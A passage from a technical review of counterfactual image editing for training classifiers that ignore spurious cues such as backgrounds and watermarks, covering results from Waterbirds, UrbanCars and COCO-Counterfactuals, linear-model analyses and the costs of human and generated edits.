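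The advantage nearly disappeared on other datasets. On six versions of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds, swapping backgrounds did better in four and worse in two, with differences of 0.2 to 6.5 points. On a set of four vehicle types, the two methods scored 87.2% and 87.5%, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. These tasks have four classes, so a picture with the corgi erased does not have to count as one particular other breed. That may be why erasing objects did relatively better there, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

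Sauer and Geiger kept the original images in the training set. They trained an ImageNet classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images, using a generator that chooses a random class separately for the shape, texture and background. To measure reliance on backgrounds, they compared accuracy on ImageNet-9 objects when the background came from the same class and when it came from a random class. The gap was 7.3 points after ordinary training and 3.3 points with the generated images. A classifier trained only on objects with random backgrounds had a gap of 0.2 points, but it scored 73.3% on ordinary images, compared with 95.6% after ordinary training. The lower score may be due to its smaller training set.

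Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining 3.3 points to differences between generated and real images. Under the linear model, another possible reason is that half of the training images still had their original backgrounds. Consistent with this, adding more generated images always helped in their experiments with coloured digits. On ImageNet, however, using more generated images than real ones brought no further gain.

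### Gains from the pairs and gains from the loss

All these methods treat an edited image as one more training example. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, also used the relation between an original and its edited copy, in both text and images. Their method looks at the gradient g of the classifier's output with respect to its input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. If xᵢ is an original and xⱼ its label-changing copy, the difference d = xⱼ − xᵢ is a change that should alter the output. The method adds the loss

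1 − (g·d) ÷ (‖g‖ ‖d‖),

which is zero when g and d point the same way. The inputs are lists of numbers that represent the text or image, not raw words or pixels.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector. After a complete edit, d points on average along the robust features, so the loss pushes the weights towards μᵣ and away from the background. After a narrow edit, d contains only the features that the editor changed, so the loss reduces the weights on all other features, including the other robust ones. In the linear model, this loss makes the problem with narrow edits worse, whereas PairCFR's contrastive loss encourages use of the unedited context.

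For images, Teney and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and had the classifier decide which of 80 kinds of object each picture contains. Other researchers had already made edited copies of the pictures by erasing objects. Erasing suits this task better than it suits Waterbirds, because "no person" is a correct label for a picture with the person erased. A single edit can also change one label and keep another, as when removing the surfer from a picture changes the answer for "person" but not for "surfboard".

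The table separates the effect of the edited data from the effect of the loss. The COCO figures are mean average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The other figures are the percentage accuracy of small classifiers trained on Kaushik and colleagues' edited texts. In the last column, the loss used random pairs of examples instead of pairing originals with their edited copies.

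| Test data | Originals | With edits | With edits and loss | Loss on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| COCO, objects erased | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| COCO, new combinations | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Amazon | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Tweets | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

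On images with erased objects, the edited data added 5.9 points and the loss added 1.2, for a total gain of 7.1. Part of the 5.9 may come from training on similar images, since the same program made the training and test edits. On erased images whose combinations of objects never occur in training, the loss added 1.7 points and the data added 1.2. The loss's benefit on COCO vanished when the pairs were random, so it depended on matching each edited copy with its original.

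The text results are harder to interpret. On Amazon and Yelp reviews, the edits helped more than the loss, but the baseline had only half as many examples. On MNLI, the edits lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and the loss raised it by 4.4. Random pairs gave 3.3 of those 4.4 points, so most of the gain did not come from the edits. With film reviews, random pairs reduced the classifier's accuracy on Amazon to near chance. This shows that a wrong direction does harm, which is a weaker finding than the one from COCO.

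Teney and colleagues also tested their method on questions about pictures. They made edited copies of the pictures by hiding the regions that people had looked at to find the answer. With a basic model and open-ended questions, the edited data raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, but adding the loss lowered it to 44.7%.

A label-preserving pair calls for the opposite treatment, because the difference between its members should not affect the output. Yadav and colleagues made four copies of each Waterbirds image, two with water backgrounds and two with land. They first trained the network to give two copies of the same bird similar internal representations and to keep those of other images apart. They then trained the classifier with GroupDRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra weight to the combination of label and background with the highest loss. For label-changing pairs,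 PairCFR instead pushes the representations of the original and its copy apart.

The full method scored 92.5% on the worst combination. Without the step that uses the pairs, it scored 89.6%, which is lower than the 91.6% listed for GroupDRO with no edited images. The pairs therefore seem to have contributed more than the extra images did. But the comparison with GroupDRO is shaky, because Roder and Schweighofer measured only 82.2% for it on the same dataset. The method is also sensitive to details. For example, using one learning rate for all layers lowered the score to 85.8%, a bigger loss than leaving out the step that uses the pairs.

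### Editors that guess the context

If an editor always assumes the most likely context, a classifier trained on the edits can still rely on context. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* proves this for label-preserving edits. Its main example is a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product.

In this example, nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic. A positive tone usually means that the reviewer liked the product, so an editor asked for the opposite opinion writes a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer uses a positive tone for a product they dislike and a neutral tone for one they like. The editor doesn't think of this case, so they never write a neutral version. Training then teaches the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but doesn't teach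 it to treat neutral reviews the same way.

A small numerical example in the paper's proof shows the same gap, and it is easy to picture as a photograph. Suppose the brightness of a bird in a picture is

X = Z + 2U,

where Z is the light, −1 for dim and +1 for bright with equal probability, and U is the plumage, −1 for dark, 0 for medium and 1 for pale, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A brightness of 1 can mean a medium bird in bright light or a pale bird in dim light. The second is twice as likely, because pale birds are twice as common as medium ones.

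An editor that picks one explanation therefore treats the image as a pale bird in dim light. Turning up the light gives a copy with brightness 3. The editor doesn't make the copy with brightness −1, which a medium bird would have in dim light. Across all four possible values, this editor links 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, so the classifier can still treat the two pairs differently. An editor that used both explanations would link all four values, and the classifier would have to ignore brightness.

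The theorem shows only that the copies fail to rule out reliance on context, and a classifier trained on them might still ignore context. For images, the danger probably depends on how much the editor has to infer. A program that pastes a gull into a forest has little to infer, because the old background is visible and the program replaces all of it. A generator that shows the same gull at noon has to infer how much of its grey is plumage and how much is evening light. If it always picks the more likely explanation, more copies from the same generator will not cover the others. Sampling the context in proportion to its probability, as the paper suggests, would produce some copies from the less likely explanations too.

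## How many kinds of image edit are needed

Label-preserving edits leave robust features intact, but they protect a classifier only against the spurious features they vary. For example, moving gulls from the sea into forests does not stop a classifier from relying on a photo agency's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of waterbirds.

### Two spurious features in the linear model

Suppose the robust feature has mean y, and the background and the watermark each have mean my, with m² = 1/2. The squared means of the two spurious features then sum to 1, so together they are as strong as the robust feature. All the noise has variance 1, as before. Least squares requires, for each feature i with mean mᵢy,

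wᵢ + mᵢ Σⱼ mⱼwⱼ = mᵢ,

so every weight is mᵢ times the same coefficient, 1/(1 + Σⱼ mⱼ²). The sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, which gives a coefficient of 1/3.

Adding a copy of each image with the same bird and watermark but a background from the other class reduces the background's weight to 0, which removes the background from the sum. The watermark's coefficient rises to 1/(1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.4.

The coefficients of the watermark and the robust feature have both risen, the latter from 1/3 to 0.4. Only the ratio between them affects the predictions, and that ratio is the same as before, so the classifier has not switched to the watermark. However, the background can no longer help to outweigh a misleading watermark. The table shows the resulting accuracy, where "reversed" means that a feature points to the wrong class.

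| Test images | No edits | Backgrounds edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | 92% | 89% | 84% |
| Background reversed | 76% | 89% | 84% |
| Watermark reversed | 76% | 66% | 84% |
| Both reversed | 50% | 66% | 84% |

Editing only the backgrounds lowers accuracy by 10 points on images where only the watermark misleads, but raises it by 16 points on images where both the background and the watermark mislead, which is where accuracy had been lowest. Someone who tested only the third row would conclude that the edits had made the model worse.

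### Amplified shortcuts in real networks

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto street or country scenes, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the right. The classifier has to tell city cars such as sedans from country vehicles such as trucks. In training, the scene and the second object each match the car 95% of the time, and both mismatch it in only 0.25% of images.

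After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 network scored 97.6% on images like the training data. It lost 15.3 points when only the scene was unusual, 11.2 when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 when both were.

The largest side effect came from a method that uses labels for one of the two cues and discards images to balance that cue. When it balanced the second object, the loss from an unusual scene rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Only 5% of each class has the unusual object, so balancing leaves about a tenth of the images, and the smaller training set may account for part of that rise. Some methods without such labels also did harm. CutMix, a general technique that replaces part of each training image with a patch from another, raised the loss from an unusual scene from 15.3 to 45.0 points. EIIL, which guesses the labels of a cue, raised the loss from an unusual object from 11.2 to 24.7 points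 in one of its two versions.

Edits aimed at the cues did much less damage. Chang and colleagues' method, which erases objects and changes backgrounds, removed the loss from an unusual object and cut the loss from both cues to 19.4 points. The loss from an unusual scene rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also found a previously unnoticed cue in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network often classified the images as cartons.

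They then retrained the network's last layer with edits aimed at one cue at a time. Changing textures or backgrounds reduced reliance on the targeted cue. But a watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which they count as amplification. ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the difference is three images. With background edits, the overall accuracy loss from watermarks fell slightly, from 25.4 to 25.0 points. The evidence that edits aimed at one cue amplify other shortcuts is therefore much weaker than the evidence about CutMix and the methods that use or guess labels.

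A single last layer trained on all three kinds of edit relied more on each cue than a layer trained only on the edits for that cue. For backgrounds, the accuracy gap was 5.19 points without edits, 4.67 with background edits alone and 5.08 with all three kinds. Li and colleagues attribute this to incompatible edits. Another possible reason is that each kind makes up a smaller share of the mixture. To address the problem, they train a separate last layer for each kind of edit, plus a classifier that weights the layers for each image. This reduced the background gap to 3.82 points.

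### When the remaining cues no longer matter

*MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts at once but leaves the effect of their interaction to future work. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) works out this effect for a model in which each cue either agrees or disagrees with the label. A cue that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images contributes its log-odds, ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), to the classifier's score. The robust feature contributes in the same way. Redrawing the background of every training image at random reduces the background's contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

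If the robust feature is intact in the test image, the classifier is then right on every combination of misleading cues exactly when that feature's log-odds exceed the sum of the log-odds for all the unedited cues. Two cues that each agree with the label 95% of the time have log-odds of 2.9 each. An object that the classifier could recognise 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6, which outweighs one cue but not both, so one kind of edit is enough. If the classifier could recognise the object only 90% of the time, with log-odds of 2.2, it would need both kinds.

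So the number of edit types needed depends on how easy the object is to recognise, and the strongest cues should be edited first. In this model, adding an edit type never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, though it can lower accuracy on others, as in the table above.

### Adding edit types without adding images

In text, Joshi and He added edit types one at a time while keeping the training set the same size. Alavi ran the closest counterpart for images, training a network to tell cats from dogs on 8,000 small photographs with four artificial cues added: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The program redrew the chosen cues at random each time the network saw an image during training, so adding edit types did not add images. The table gives accuracy in percent for each number of redrawn cues,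 averaged over all the ways of choosing that many.

| Cues edited | Images like the training data | Average of 16 combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 51.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 98.3 | 51.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 53.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 51.8 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Using three of the four edit types together usually achieved almost nothing, whereas using all four solved most of the problem. In the text experiment, accuracy had risen as the number of types grew. The log-odds rule explains the sudden jump with images. The network can tell a cat from a dog only about 73% of the time in these pictures, which gives log-odds of 1.0. Any one cue has log-odds of 2.9, so a single unedited cue outweighs the animal. The only set of three that helped much reached 22.1%, and it left out the tint, the cue that networks tended to rely on least.

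This is a harsh test, because the objects in most photographs are easier to recognise than these cats and dogs. Alavi also pasted birds onto land and water scenes, as in Waterbirds, and added a watermark that matched the type of bird in 90% of training images. Here either type of edit helped considerably on its own. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% without edits to 85.8% with watermark edits alone, 93.4% with background edits alone and 98.2% with both.

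The side effects also appeared in these photographs. Editing backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and editing watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background was misleading. These losses follow the pattern in the linear model, but they are smaller than the gains on the worst combination.

Training a classifier to ignore some cues can shift its reliance to others instead of reducing its reliance on cues in general. Alavi showed this by adding four more cues to the cat and dog pictures and editing only the original four. On images where some of the new cues were misleading and the original four were not, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

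The share of images edited also matters. Editing all four types brought the worst combination to 70.9% when every image was edited, but to only 40.3% when about half of the cat and dog images kept their original cues.

### How researchers choose the edits

The simplest method is to use a fixed list of edits, such as swapping backgrounds, adding or removing watermarks and changing textures. The list covers only what its author thought of. Nobody would have included watermarks for ImageNet before someone noticed them on the training images of cartons. The problem was hard to notice from the standard test images, because none of their cartons has a watermark and the only symptom was a low accuracy of 48% on that class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual tests have the same limitation, since they check whether a model avoids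 known shortcuts and not whether it uses relevant features.

A language model can extend the list by rewriting captions, for example from "a gull on a beach" to "a gull in a car park". An image generator then redraws the picture to match. These captions cover what a person would mention, so they are unlikely to include a slight tint or a faint pattern of stripes, even though a network can use both.

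Another approach starts from the classifier's errors. In Alavi's version, a program collects held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, along with the training images that it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model captions both groups. A language model and CLIP identify possible differences in setting, such as more forests in one group. An editor adds or removes each suspected cue, and the program keeps the cues that change the classifier's score by more than a harmless edit does.

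This procedure found the background in Waterbirds and both cues in UrbanCars. In one run on Waterbirds with watermarks, it found the watermark only after a first round of edits had dealt with the background, so a single search may not be enough.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the classifier has to recognise blond hair, the procedure never identified gender as a cue from captions alone. The language model had been told to look for differences in the setting, not in the main subject. Comparing the images with words using CLIP did identify gender. On a hard version of the dog-breed dataset Spawrious, the held-out pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures, so the classifier made at most five errors per breed. With so few errors to analyse, the procedure confirmed vague ideas such as "scattered background". It can find a cue only if the available images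 include some exceptions to it.

The same approach did poorly on NLI, where it confirmed differences in style but never word overlap or negation. Training on all twelve available types of label-preserving rewrite gave 64.7% on the HANS test, compared with 62.8% for the selected edits and 59.0% without edits. When edits are easy to make, using every type may work at least as well as trying to pick the right ones.

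### Several distinct edits of one image

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) makes several different edits of each image. The method uses a pretrained vision model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and a dictionary of directions in which those numbers can be changed, each meant to stand for one concept. Moving the numbers along one direction and decoding the result gives an image with one thing changed. Repeating this with other directions gives different kinds of edit, whereas earlier fast methods produced one edit per image, which often mixed several changes.

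The method can also rank the directions by how often the edited image flips a classifier's answer. Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The top directions included graffiti, a cue that other researchers had already reported, and railway tracks, which were a new finding. The edited pictures showed that the "tracks" direction meant a central view down a receding track rather than rails in general. The directions automatically named "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence, so a person reading only the names would have misjudged them.

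The dictionary and the use of flips (changes in the network's answer) both limit what this method can find. In Alavi's experiment with eight cues, changing one cue altered at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven were usually enough to keep the answer the same. A search based on flips found nothing in three of five runs, while a search based on changes in the score found all eight cues every time. A ranking by flips could miss redundant cues in natural photographs for the same reason.

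### Edits that change too much or too little

Even a well-chosen edit can go wrong when it is made by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. According to *Causal-Adapter* (2026), changing one attribute with earlier diffusion methods often causes unintended changes to others. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) write that written instructions are often too imprecise and that keeping a subject recognisable remains difficult.

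Some accompanying changes are correct. For example, an older man may well have less hair. *Causal-Adapter* handles such changes with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence others. Someone has to supply the graph, so the method helps control known attributes but not discover unknown cues.

Alavi measured the problem on 200 images from each of three datasets. InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written editing instructions, altered the bird or car itself in 75% to 81% of edits. An automatic checker accepted many of these edits, and 39% to 81% of all the edits it accepted had an altered object.

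Repainting only the area outside the object solved this, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits in the main experiment changed the type of background, although some were not meant to. No editor could reliably add or remove a watermark. The table compares accuracy on the worst combination after training with generated edits and after training with exact edits, which a program makes by recombining the original parts of each image.

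| Dataset | No edits | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | 42.8 | not available |

Besides their quality, the exact edits had the advantage that the language model only had to choose among the operations used to build each dataset. But the search had usually identified the right cues, so most of the shortfall comes from the editor.

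Unrequested changes can sometimes help. In UrbanCars, repainting the scene often also removed or replaced the accompanying object, such as a cow or hydrant, so one kind of edit varied two cues. In the run that Alavi examined most closely, the accuracy drop from an unusual object fell from 10.1 points to 2.8, while the drop from an unusual scene rose from 8.3 to 12.1.

A harmful edit does more damage when the set of edit types is incomplete. Alavi replaced the bird in some edited images with one from the other class but kept the old label. When the program varied only the background, an error rate of 5% lowered accuracy on the worst combination from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the network could still rely on the watermark. When the program varied both the background and the watermark, accuracy with 10% errors was still 85.9%, and it rose to 96.9% without the penalty Alavi normally adds in training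 when the network gives an image and its edited copy different predictions.

### Whether pretrained models still gain

On NLI, human edits seemed to help less as language models improved, and eventually to do harm. Alavi repeated the experiment on birds with watermarks using six pretrained networks. The figures are accuracies on the worst combination.

| Network | Pretraining | No edits | Both cues edited |
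|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 54.7 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 65.9 | 98.3 |
| Small vision transformer | Larger ImageNet | 69.0 | 98.5 |
| Base vision transformer | Larger ImageNet | 81.9 | 99.4 |
| Base vision transformer | CLIP | 81.4 | 98.8 |
| Large vision transformer | CLIP | 85.4 | 99.3 |

The gain falls from 42 points to 14 only because the stronger networks start with fewer errors. The edits remove 93% to 97% of the errors in every row. Pretraining may even make edits more effective. When Alavi retrained only the last layer of the pretrained ResNet-50, the network reached 95.7%, so it already represented the bird well and mainly had to stop using the other cues. The same procedure reached only 19.0% on the cat and dog network, which had no pretraining, while retraining the whole network reached 71.3%.

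These results are not directly comparable with those for RoBERTa. Alavi's test images vary exactly the same cues as the edits, while MNLI contains kinds of text that the editors never saw. The NLI edits could also hide robust features, which background swaps do not do.

Gains are smaller on natural images. Li and colleagues applied their method with separate last layers to a large vision transformer pretrained by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. This reduced the loss from watermarks from 4.4 to 1.7 points and the background gap from 3.5 to 2.8. For ResNet-50, the same edits had reduced the watermark loss from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8. Better pretraining does not remove every shortcut. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images, with only its last layer trained on ImageNet, had a background gap of 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the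 same architecture trained on ImageNet alone.

DINOv3, which Bender and colleagues used for their classifier of railway cars, is the most recent vision model with a measured gain from edited images. One round of training on edits along the "tracks" direction raised the classifier's average accuracy over the combinations of car and track from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of its errors. This result covers only one pair of classes and one cue. Alavi did not fine-tune large vision-language models, and no one appears to have published a measurement of how much current ones gain from edited images.

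## Costs and fair baselines for edited images

The price of an edited image has four parts: producing it, checking that the intended thing changed, checking that nothing else did, and replacing the edits that fail. Suppose producing an edit costs g and the two checks cost k₁ and k₂. A share q₁ of the edits passes the check for the intended change, and a share q₂ of those also passes the check for unwanted changes. If the buyer skips the second check for edits that have already failed, each usable edit costs

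(g + k₁ + q₁k₂) ÷ (q₁q₂).

Checking for unwanted changes is harder for images than for text. A program can list every word an editor changed in a review, but an image generator often redraws the whole picture, so someone has to look for small changes to the bird as well as the large change to the background.

### Pairs made by people

Before image generators were good enough to make pairs, researchers searched for them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues did this in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Models could often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". To counter this, the researchers showed each worker a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original photograph. The worker picked one for which the question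 still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph.

The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and about 9% of the photographs they picked did not change the answer. So 100 questions gave about 71 valid pairs and took 780 answers from the checkers, or 11 per valid pair. The two photographs in a pair also differ in many ways besides the answer. Goyal and colleagues considered fine-grained editing of real photographs impossible at the time. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had avoided editing photographs by using clip art, which people rearranged to flip the answer to a yes/no question. This produced 10,295 edited scenes for training, though some scenes could not be suitably edited with the clip-art library.

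Goyal and colleagues included an equal-size comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions collected in pairs.

| Model | Original questions | Pairs, equal size | Pairs, double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the question | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| Simple image-and-question network | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Network with attention | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

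For the three models that use the image, training on pairs added 1.6 to 1.9 points with the training set size held equal, and doubling the number of examples added another 2.4 to 3.1. As with BERT on Amazon reviews, more than half of the gain came from having more data. The test also favoured the pairs, because workers had collected the test questions the same way as the pairs.

For *MagicBrush*, Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2023) hired 19 workers who had passed a quiz and a trial period. Each worker thought up a change to a photograph, marked the region to alter, and tried different descriptions in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 until the result looked right. The 10,388 edits cost about $11,000, with $8,000 spent through Mechanical Turk and $3,000 paid to OpenAI. That is about $1.06 per edit, close to the 94 cents that Kaushik and colleagues spent per edited text. The work took an estimated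 529 hours, or about three minutes per edit.

The price covers failed attempts, since workers kept trying until they succeeded or gave up. It includes little independent checking, as the researchers inspected only 5% of editing sessions after the trial period. They estimate that fewer than 5% of the edits contain small unrequested changes or look slightly unnatural. Workers could also choose changes that DALL-E 2 handled well, so someone who needs a particular bird replaced in a particular photograph would probably pay more.

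### Generator prices and failure rates

Automatic editing is much cheaper. Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025) spent about $100,000 making the 386,000 examples in *Pico-Banana-400K* with Google's Nano Banana, which edits images from written instructions. Each example cost about 26 cents, and some contain several edits. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the results, and the program tried each instruction up to three times. Replacing one kind of object with another succeeded 83% of the time, but moving an object only 59%.

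The judge's score gives 40% of the weight to following the instruction, 25% to seamless blending, 20% to preserving the rest of the picture and 15% to technical quality. An edit passes at about 0.7. An edit with full marks on the other three criteria would therefore score 0.8 and pass even if it preserved nothing else in the picture. A buyer of counterfactual pairs would need to require preservation separately.

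Chen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEdit-12M*, scored consistency with the original image separately from instruction following. They made 12 million edits with openly available models for about $250,000, or 2 cents each, including automatic checks. Before filtering, 82.8% of the edits got full marks for following the instruction. About 79% of all edits got full marks for both, which is 96% of those that followed the instruction. These rates may be too high, because the model that judged the edits had also written the instructions. Only about 22% of edits by InstructPix2Pix, the older editor that Alavi tested, left the object unchanged.

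Commercial generators cost more. *Banana100* (2026) reports spending over $4,000 on a dataset of 28,000 images from Nano Banana Pro, or about 14 cents per image.

The next table uses the formula to show how much preservation affects the cost per usable edit, in cents. The calculation assumes that 83% of edits make the intended change and that each human check costs 11 cents, the lower estimate for three opinions on a sentence pair.

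| Price of producing an edit | 96% preserve the rest | 22% preserve the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 28 | 121 |
| 14 cents | 43 | 187 |

If the editing model tends to alter the object, a generated edit costs more than one made by a person with DALL-E 2. Current editors are probably much better than InstructPix2Pix, but the table suggests paying more for a generator that leaves the object unchanged. Cutting out the object and pasting it onto a new background mostly avoids unwanted changes because the program copies the object's pixels exactly, and only the outlines then need checking.

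### Fast counterfactual generators

Computing time is almost no longer a constraint for generators designed to probe classifiers. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) describes an early version of the method that Bender and colleagues later used on railway cars. On one graphics processor, this version produced about 64 edits per second for simple synthetic pictures and 12 for portraits, compared with 0.01 to 3 for older methods. However, only 10% to 49% of its edits were valid, meaning they changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second network trained separately to imitate it. The second network guards against invisible pixel changes that fool only one classifier.

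Bender and colleagues raised the share of valid edits to 82% for the synthetic pictures and 59% for portraits, at 48 and 14 edits per second. On microscope images of tissue, their method made one edit every three seconds, and 58% were valid. The most reliable older method took about 50 seconds per portrait, but 97% of its edits were valid. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate implied by the ScaleEdit figures, each portrait edit cost 0.004 cents with the new method and 2.8 cents with the older one, both small compared with the cost of a human check.

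A valid flip may still not be a useful training example. If an edit meant to expose a shortcut in a blond-hair classifier changes the hair colour itself, a "teacher" (a person or another model) discards it. If it changes only something else, such as the person's apparent sex, it goes into the training set with its old label. A person who judges 200 edits along each of 10 directions for three classifiers must make 6,000 decisions. Bender and colleagues reduce this to 10 by showing the teacher a sample of edits from each direction and applying one verdict to every edit in that direction.

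Giving one verdict per direction saves checking but works less well when a direction mixes several changes. On the synthetic pictures, training with either kind of checking removed about 80% of the classifier's errors, averaged over the combinations of label and cue. On portraits, training removed 33% with individual checks but only 21% with one verdict per direction.

Failures are also more common in varied photographs. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the method predicted that changing the water jet would flip 444 answers. When the classifier was given the edited images, 109 answers flipped, and the water jet had changed as intended in 92 of those. Many of the edits that survive on ImageNet redraw the scene instead of changing one thing.

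### How COCO-Counterfactuals was made

Le, Lal and Howard (2023) made the image-caption pairs in *COCO-Counterfactuals* without human editors. They started from 25,014 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A language model replaced one noun in each caption, for example changing the remote in a child's hand to a toy. Filters kept replacements that were natural and close in meaning to the original.

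Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then generated a picture from each caption. If generated separately, the two pictures might show different children in different rooms. Prompt-to-Prompt keeps most of the scene the same by sharing part of the generator's internal layout information between them. The right amount of sharing varies, so Le and colleagues generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, using different amounts of sharing. They used CLIP to discard pictures that did not fit their captions, then chose the pair whose visual difference best matched the difference in wording.

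Of 24,508 caption pairs, 17,410 had at least one acceptable pair of pictures, and each published pair took about 141 attempts on average. Both pictures in a pair are generated, including the one for the original caption. By contrast, every pair in the edited film review data includes a naturally occurring review.

Professional annotators then saw each picture with both captions and chose the one that fitted. They chose the intended caption for 79.1% of the pictures made from original captions and 67.3% of those made from altered ones. If the two kinds of error were independent, both pictures would match their captions in 53% of pairs. Pictures failed the check more often when the altered noun referred to a person or group of people (1,864 of 4,117, or 45%) than when it did not (about 24%).

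### Results at equal size

Le and colleagues continued training CLIP on the pairs, running each set-up 25 times. Each retrieval score is the average of how often the right caption or picture is among the top one, top five and top ten matches. Flickr30k is a separate collection of captioned photographs. The last column shows average accuracy over six image-classification datasets.

| Additional training data | Retrieval, Flickr30k | Retrieval, COCO | Classification |
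|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.13 | 60.49 | 78.36 |
| 13,928 real | 89.06 | 69.23 | 78.85 |
| 13,928, half of them generated | 89.05 | 68.25 | 79.46 |
| 13,926 real and 20,894 generated | 89.53 | 69.58 | 79.20 |

With training sets of equal size, the generated pairs tied with real ones on Flickr30k and scored a point lower on COCO. Huang and colleagues found a similar tie for sentence pairs. Adding 20,894 generated examples to the real ones raised the Flickr30k score by 0.47 points, a statistically significant gain. But Le and colleagues did not train on 34,820 real examples, the same total, so the gain may come from the larger training set. Increasing the number of generated examples to 27,853 lowered the score slightly, to 89.41.

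The half-generated set led by 0.61 points in classification, mostly because of one dataset, CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.7%. Averaged over the other five datasets, the lead was only 0.17 points. The altered nouns matched CIFAR-100's class names in 3,446 generated examples, far more than for any other dataset, so the model may have benefited from seeing more pictures of those classes. Training on an equal number of unpaired generated pictures of the same things would have tested this.

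### Whether wrong labels would matter in classification

Removing the faulty pictures made almost no difference. CLIP scored 89.36 on Flickr30k with only the 20,385 generated examples that the annotators had matched correctly, and 89.53 with the unfiltered set. Le and colleagues conclude that their method does not need human checks.

That conclusion is reasonable for captions. Among 100 faulty examples they inspected, 23 lacked a detail, such as the dirt in a dirty room, and 15 had two captions that were both true, as when one says "girl" and the other says "kid". Another 15 were annotators' mistakes. CLIP learns by matching each picture with its caption from a large batch, and a kitchen scene missing the tray its caption mentions still fits that caption better than most of the others.

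A failed label-changing edit in classification is a different kind of error. If a generator is asked to turn a gull into a sparrow and leaves the gull, the training set contains a gull labelled "landbird". The linear model shows what happens when a share f of the edits fails in this way. With equal numbers of originals and copies, least squares gives

2wᵣ + f·wₛ = 1 − f

f·wᵣ + 2wₛ = 0

so the spurious weight is −f/2 times the robust one. If a third of the edits fail, the classifier still scores 84% where the background is uninformative, the same as with perfect edits. It scores 79% instead of 84% where the background matches the object. Random failures do little harm in this model because each mislabelled gull is outweighed by correctly labelled ones.

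But the model assumes unlimited data and evenly spread failures, and real networks can react much more strongly. In Alavi's experiments, wrong birds in 5% of the background edits cancelled the edits' benefit. Failures may also cluster, as they did with people in COCO-Counterfactuals. A generator that usually fails to change one species would teach the classifier a wrong rule about that species. The result for captions is therefore a weak reason to skip checks in classification. It would be better to check a few hundred edits of each class and then decide which classes need full checking.

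### Real images from the generator's own training data

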